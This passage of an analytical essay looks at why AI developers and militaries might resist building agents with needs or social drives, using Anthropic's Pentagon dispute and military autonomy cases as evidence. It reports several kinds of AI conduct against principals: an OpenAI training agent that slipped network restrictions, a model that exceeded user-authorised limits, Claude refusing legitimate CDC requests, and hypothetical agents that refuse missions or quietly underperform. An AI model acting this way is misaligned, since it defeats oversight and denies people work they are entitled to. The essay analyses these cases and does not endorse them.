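The biggest AI companies haven't announced agents of either kind, despite the broad appeal that Byrnes reports and Hinton's claim that countries would share the technique. But they have had to decide how much speed and revenue to give up for safety, and two of them made very different decisions in the same year.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced the policy in which it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives almost the same rule, since a leader with a smaller lead can take less care without falling behind. Anthropic still takes precautions under the new policy, which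 relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, but these cost far less than pausing. A company that promised to keep a social drive that made its agents perform worse would face the same temptation to weaken its promise.

On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run and said it would also pause other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use that involved tools. Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had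 authorised.

These decisions show that a leading company will delay its best product when it fears losing control of it. An uncontrolled agent endangers OpenAI as well as everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms hold back most readily when they share the danger. But OpenAI was prepared to wait for obedience, which both designs may reduce. An agent that left its assigned task to help an injured stranger would also have gone beyond its authorised limits. A developer that had just withheld a model for that fault would probably be wary of deliberately adding a motive that produced it.

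Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that limits on AI models needn't ruin a business. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The figure comes from one unnamed source, but other reports also describe very fast growth. Over the same period, the company sold models that refuse some requests and kept some of its limits in a dispute with the Pentagon.

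Anthropic could have grown fast even if its limits on Claude lost it some customers. Suppose a better coding model doubles a company's sales and its refusals drive away 2 per cent of customers. Sales still rise by 96 per cent, and an outsider can't tell that the refusals cost anything. Most customers probably bought Claude for its ability and rarely asked for anything it would refuse. To measure how the limits affected sales, Anthropic would have to sell the same model with and without them, and it has good reasons not to.

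Businesses could also prefer well-behaved models without wanting models with needs or drives. A business may want a model that won't help a thief, because theft could bring lawsuits and bad publicity, but not one that feels sorry for suppliers.

### Objections to machines that seem to need something

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that developers shouldn't build AI that seems to be conscious, and that an AI shouldn't claim to suffer or to want a life of its own. He worried mainly that people might come to believe in a chatbot's suffering and campaign for its rights.

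Masuda wants almost the opposite. He considers Nicobo's ability to "make users feel like it's alive" one of its greatest values. Groove X is more careful. It concedes that Lovot may not be a living creature but promises that it will warm its owner's heart.

Suleyman's rule would have odd results if companies applied it to the two designs. A delivery robot with a genuine need could comply if it turned back from the flooded underpass without complaining. Nicobo, which has no apparent stake in anything, would break the rule every time it seemed to sulk. Social drives would fit the rule better than needs in one respect, since an agent can respond to a customer's feelings without claiming any itself. An approval drive is harder to reconcile with the rule, because an agent that wants people to like it wants something for itself, and would have to say so to answer candidly when a customer asked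 about its motives.

Public opinion may be a larger obstacle than Suleyman. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, reports surveys that the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran in 2023. A majority of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI, and a majority agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect. These views are consistent, because someone who thinks a machine could be wronged has a good reason not to want companies to make one.

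People's opinions about a hypothetical ban may not predict what they will buy. Many respondents may have imagined a robot from a film, and nobody asked them to choose between two delivery services at different prices. Lovot also has buyers who like the idea of a machine with feelings, though they are mostly in Japan and know that its feelings are a performance. A law against sentient AI might not cover a robot that guards its battery, because legislators would first have to decide what counts as sentience.

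The risk is greatest for companies that follow Man and Damasio closely. Other developers could describe a robot's needs as only engineering, as Candia-Rivera does, but this would be hard for a company called Feeling Machines, because its name implies that its machines feel.

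## The military record: expendable machines, inhibited soldiers and refused uses

Armies face stronger competitive pressure than any company, and some of their work is hurting people. They have had to decide how much self-protection, hesitation and refusal to tolerate from machines, soldiers and, in 2026, an AI supplier.

### Weapons meant to be lost

Military planners call equipment attritable if it is cheap enough that they can accept losing it. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as a way to counter China's advantage in numbers. The first purchase the Pentagon named was the Switchblade 600, a small aircraft that circles until its operator picks a target, then flies into it and explodes. When the deadline passed in August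 2025, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds, and the Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

A later programme, Drone Dominance, set larger targets. Under the plan announced in December 2025, 12 makers would first supply 30,000 one-way attack drones at about $5,000 each. By the last phase, five makers would supply 150,000 at about $2,300 each. Deliveries may fall short, as Replicator's did, but the plan shows that the Pentagon wants large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. Ukraine was already losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, according to an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

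A one-way drone succeeds by destroying itself, so a need to survive would interfere with its mission in the last few seconds of every successful flight. A drone that might return could behave like the delivery robot that valued itself at three times its replacement cost, and refuse missions that its commander thought worth the loss.

Building needs into drones would also cost money that the buyer would rather spend on more drones. At $2,300 each, 150,000 drones cost $345 million. If the sensors and computing for an internal state added 10 per cent to the price, the same money would buy about 13,600 fewer drones.

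Expensive platforms are the exception. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone that had cost more than $100 million, and protecting an aircraft like that might well justify some caution. The US Air Force has already bought a simple form of such caution. Since 2014 many of its F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Like the robot arm's pain reflex, the system acts on one specific danger, has no stake in its own future, and lets the pilot override it. A bodily need would be more useful in an uncrewed submarine that spends weeks out of contact, when nobody can decide for it whether to return home because of a failing pump. Even there, the navy could instead factor the submarine's price into its mission plan.

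### Why a robot can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked for the US Army Research Office on how an armed robot could obey the laws of war. In *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007) he argued that such robots might eventually behave better than soldiers. One of his main reasons was that a robot doesn't need self-preservation as a leading drive, or at all, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of its target.

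A soldier at a checkpoint sees a car approaching fast. It may contain a bomb or a frightened family, and if he waits to find out he may die. A robot can wait, and if one such car in 100 contains a bomb that destroys a $50,000 robot, waiting every time costs the army an average of $500 a car. That is a low price for not shooting the people in the other 99. Arkin also expected robots to be free of fear, anger and the desire for revenge. He cited an army survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported having mistreated noncombatants.

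This is nearly the opposite of what Man and Damasio propose, because in Arkin's example the soldier shoots early because he has something to lose. A robot at the checkpoint with a strong bodily need would have the same motive to fire. Homeostatic coupling would help little, since the robot can't sense the distress of people it can't see.

Checkpoints usually protect somebody, and the argument is weaker if soldiers are standing behind the robot, because waiting puts them at risk. An army could also use the robot's lack of self-preservation to attack more boldly, with no benefit to civilians. Finally, the argument depends on the robot being able to tell a family from a bomber after waiting, which Arkin didn't claim the robots of his time could do.

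### A robot that loses its weapons

Arkin also built something nearer to a social drive. In 2009, he and his colleague Patrick Ulam described a model of guilt for an armed robot. It worked alongside a separate program that checked each proposed strike against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Before a strike, the robot estimated the harm to civilians and their property. If the actual harm was worse than estimated, a number representing guilt went up. Each class of weapon had a threshold, and the robot lost the use of that class once guilt passed it. At maximum guilt, it couldn't fire at all. Guilt couldn't fall during a mission.

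Suppose the robot loses the use of its bombs when its guilt reaches 4, its missiles at 7 and its gun at 10. A strike that it expected to harm nobody injures two civilians, and its guilt rises from 0 to 5. It can still use its missiles and gun, but it can't use its bombs until people have reviewed the mission.

The robot only partly resembles Byrnes's design. Harm to people changes what it does next, but guilt isn't part of a reward function, so the robot doesn't come to want anything. It fires its first shot as readily as a robot without the guilt model. An army might prefer this, because a commander can read the thresholds in advance and know exactly when the robot will stop. But the commander could still lose its firepower mid-battle, when soldiers are relying on it. An enemy could also exploit the guilt model by moving civilians into the target area after the robot has made its estimate,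 much as a supplier could fake distress in front of a sympathetic buying agent.

Arkin and Ulam showed the model working in simulation, but no army is known to have fielded it. Arkin later supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they could do better than soldiers, so he presumably didn't think the model made them ready.

### Soldiers who didn't fire

Soldiers have both bodily needs and social drives, and one famous claim suggests that these motives greatly reduce how much they fire. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall wrote that no more than about a quarter of the men in a typical American infantry company in the Second World War fired their weapons in a battle, and that the usual figure was nearer 15 per cent. He put this down partly to an upbringing that made killing unthinkable. If he was right, compassion and fear kept at least three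 quarters of a company from firing.

Marshall's evidence doesn't support a figure for how many soldiers held their fire. He said he had interviewed hundreds of companies just after combat. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notes contained no sign of such statistics, and that an officer who accompanied him couldn't remember him asking the men who had fired. The historian Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the war and found little sign that soldiers were failing to fire. Some soldiers surely did hold their fire, but they may have seen no target or been afraid of drawing fire in return. That fear is a form of self-preservation, so even a correct figure would mix its effects with those of reluctance to kill.

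The US Army acted on the claim anyway. It replaced many of its round targets with man-shaped ones that popped up and fell when hit, so that shooting at a person became a habit. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, wrote in *On Killing* (1995) that firing rates rose to about 55 per cent in Korea and over 90 per cent in Vietnam. The Korean figure also came from Marshall, so the reported rise is as doubtful as the original claim.

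The episode is better evidence of how armies behave than of how compassion affects soldiers. The army believed that its soldiers' scruples reduced its firepower, so it set out to train them to fire anyway, without good data that the loss was real. Training could only add a habit and leave the scruple in place, whereas a programmer could weaken or remove an AI's sympathy term by changing one number.

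### Who is supposed to decide

US policy leaves judgement about the use of force to people. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, was in force when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency.

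This does not forbid an agent with needs or social drives. But the directive also requires testing to show that a weapon works as its commanders expect, and that would be harder to show for a machine with its own reasons for refusing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

No army has tried to buy a compassionate agent, but the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has shown how it reacts when a supplier sets limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and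 lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law was written before AI changed what surveillance could do. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said the department had other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either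 blacklist it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

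Anthropic stood to lose much more from the punishment than from the lost contract. The two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of the $65 billion annualised revenue that the company had reportedly reached by July. But Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, because defence contractors would have to drop Claude as well. More than 100 business customers also told the company that they were worried about being associated with it. A developer that counted only the lost sale in its alignment tax would have underestimated the cost many times over.

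### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, but stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. The law behind the designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she saw no reason to think Anthropic would.

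The federal appeals court in Washington considered the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined in April to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, and on 25 September it rejected Anthropic's case. The vote was two to one. RedState, a site friendly to the administration, gives a full account of the reasoning in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The act covers technology that "any person" might manipulate to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that this counts as manipulation. He accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that they made no difference. Judge Karen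 LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under this law too.

There was little evidence of actual refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same incident, in which the ordinary commercial model turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that a trained refusal can block legitimate work that its makers never meant to obstruct.

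Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November, so Anthropic seems to have entered December 2026 shut out of defence contracts but still protected by Lin's injunction from the wider ban. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described the department's plan to replace Claude in its most sensitive systems.

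### What rivals accepted

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI said its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on.

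The difference may lie in the wording, since a contract can ban "autonomous weapons" and leave the military to decide what the phrase covers. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Lin's explanation, that the government was mainly punishing public criticism, is also plausible. If Lin is right, a supplier that didn't criticize the government publicly could keep similar limits.

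The department's own account repeatedly raises the issue of control. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its research and engineering, complained in court papers that Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its limits. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. His claim is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic had held out for only two limits, and RedState says the company permitted weapons development.

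Still, Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support its operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In April, other parts of the government were arranging to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. In the race models, a leader can exercise restraint roughly in proportion to its lead, and Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity seems to have made the government that had banned it somewhat more patient.

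### Limits that travel with the machine

Anthropic's two limits were promises in a contract. Lin found that the company couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. The department could have broken them without Anthropic knowing. A social drive would be part of the model and would operate during every task, whatever the contract said.

In some ways a buyer might prefer a built-in drive. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later gave up the claim that Anthropic could access Claude Gov once the military had installed it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the drive were inside a fixed model, the military wouldn't have to call the supplier, and the drive couldn't change overnight. The department already tests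 each new Claude model before approving it, and could test for the effects of a drive at the same time.

But nobody could lift the limit in an emergency, which seems to be what the department fears most. Steptoe reports that the department was worried about deaths if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court accepted that Claude's training alone could create such a risk, even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. That reasoning would apply more strongly to an agent built to dislike human suffering than to Claude Gov.

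A drive is also vaguer than a contract. Anthropic told the military which two uses it refused, but sympathy might affect any task whose result could hurt someone. An agent that sorts intercepted messages to help choose targets might do the job a little worse without refusing it, and an officer would find that harder to notice than a refusal.

Bodily needs would cause much less trouble here, at least in software. Mass surveillance of Americans' messages doesn't endanger the computer that reads them, and neither does killing people from a safe distance, so an agent with bodily needs would not object to either. The Pentagon would have almost nothing to complain about in a product like Claude built this way, and the design wouldn't help Anthropic prevent the two uses it refused. But in an expendable drone, the need to survive would interfere with the mission, while sympathy would interfere only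 if the drone could perceive its victims.

Suppliers would probably make a separate edition for the military. Claude Gov was already a separate model with fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and a supplier could sell hospitals a sympathetic agent and the army one with the sympathy term set near zero. A supplier that refused to make a military edition could survive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But a company with fewer other customers might not be able to afford to lose the army's business, and the army would still buy its agents from another supplier.
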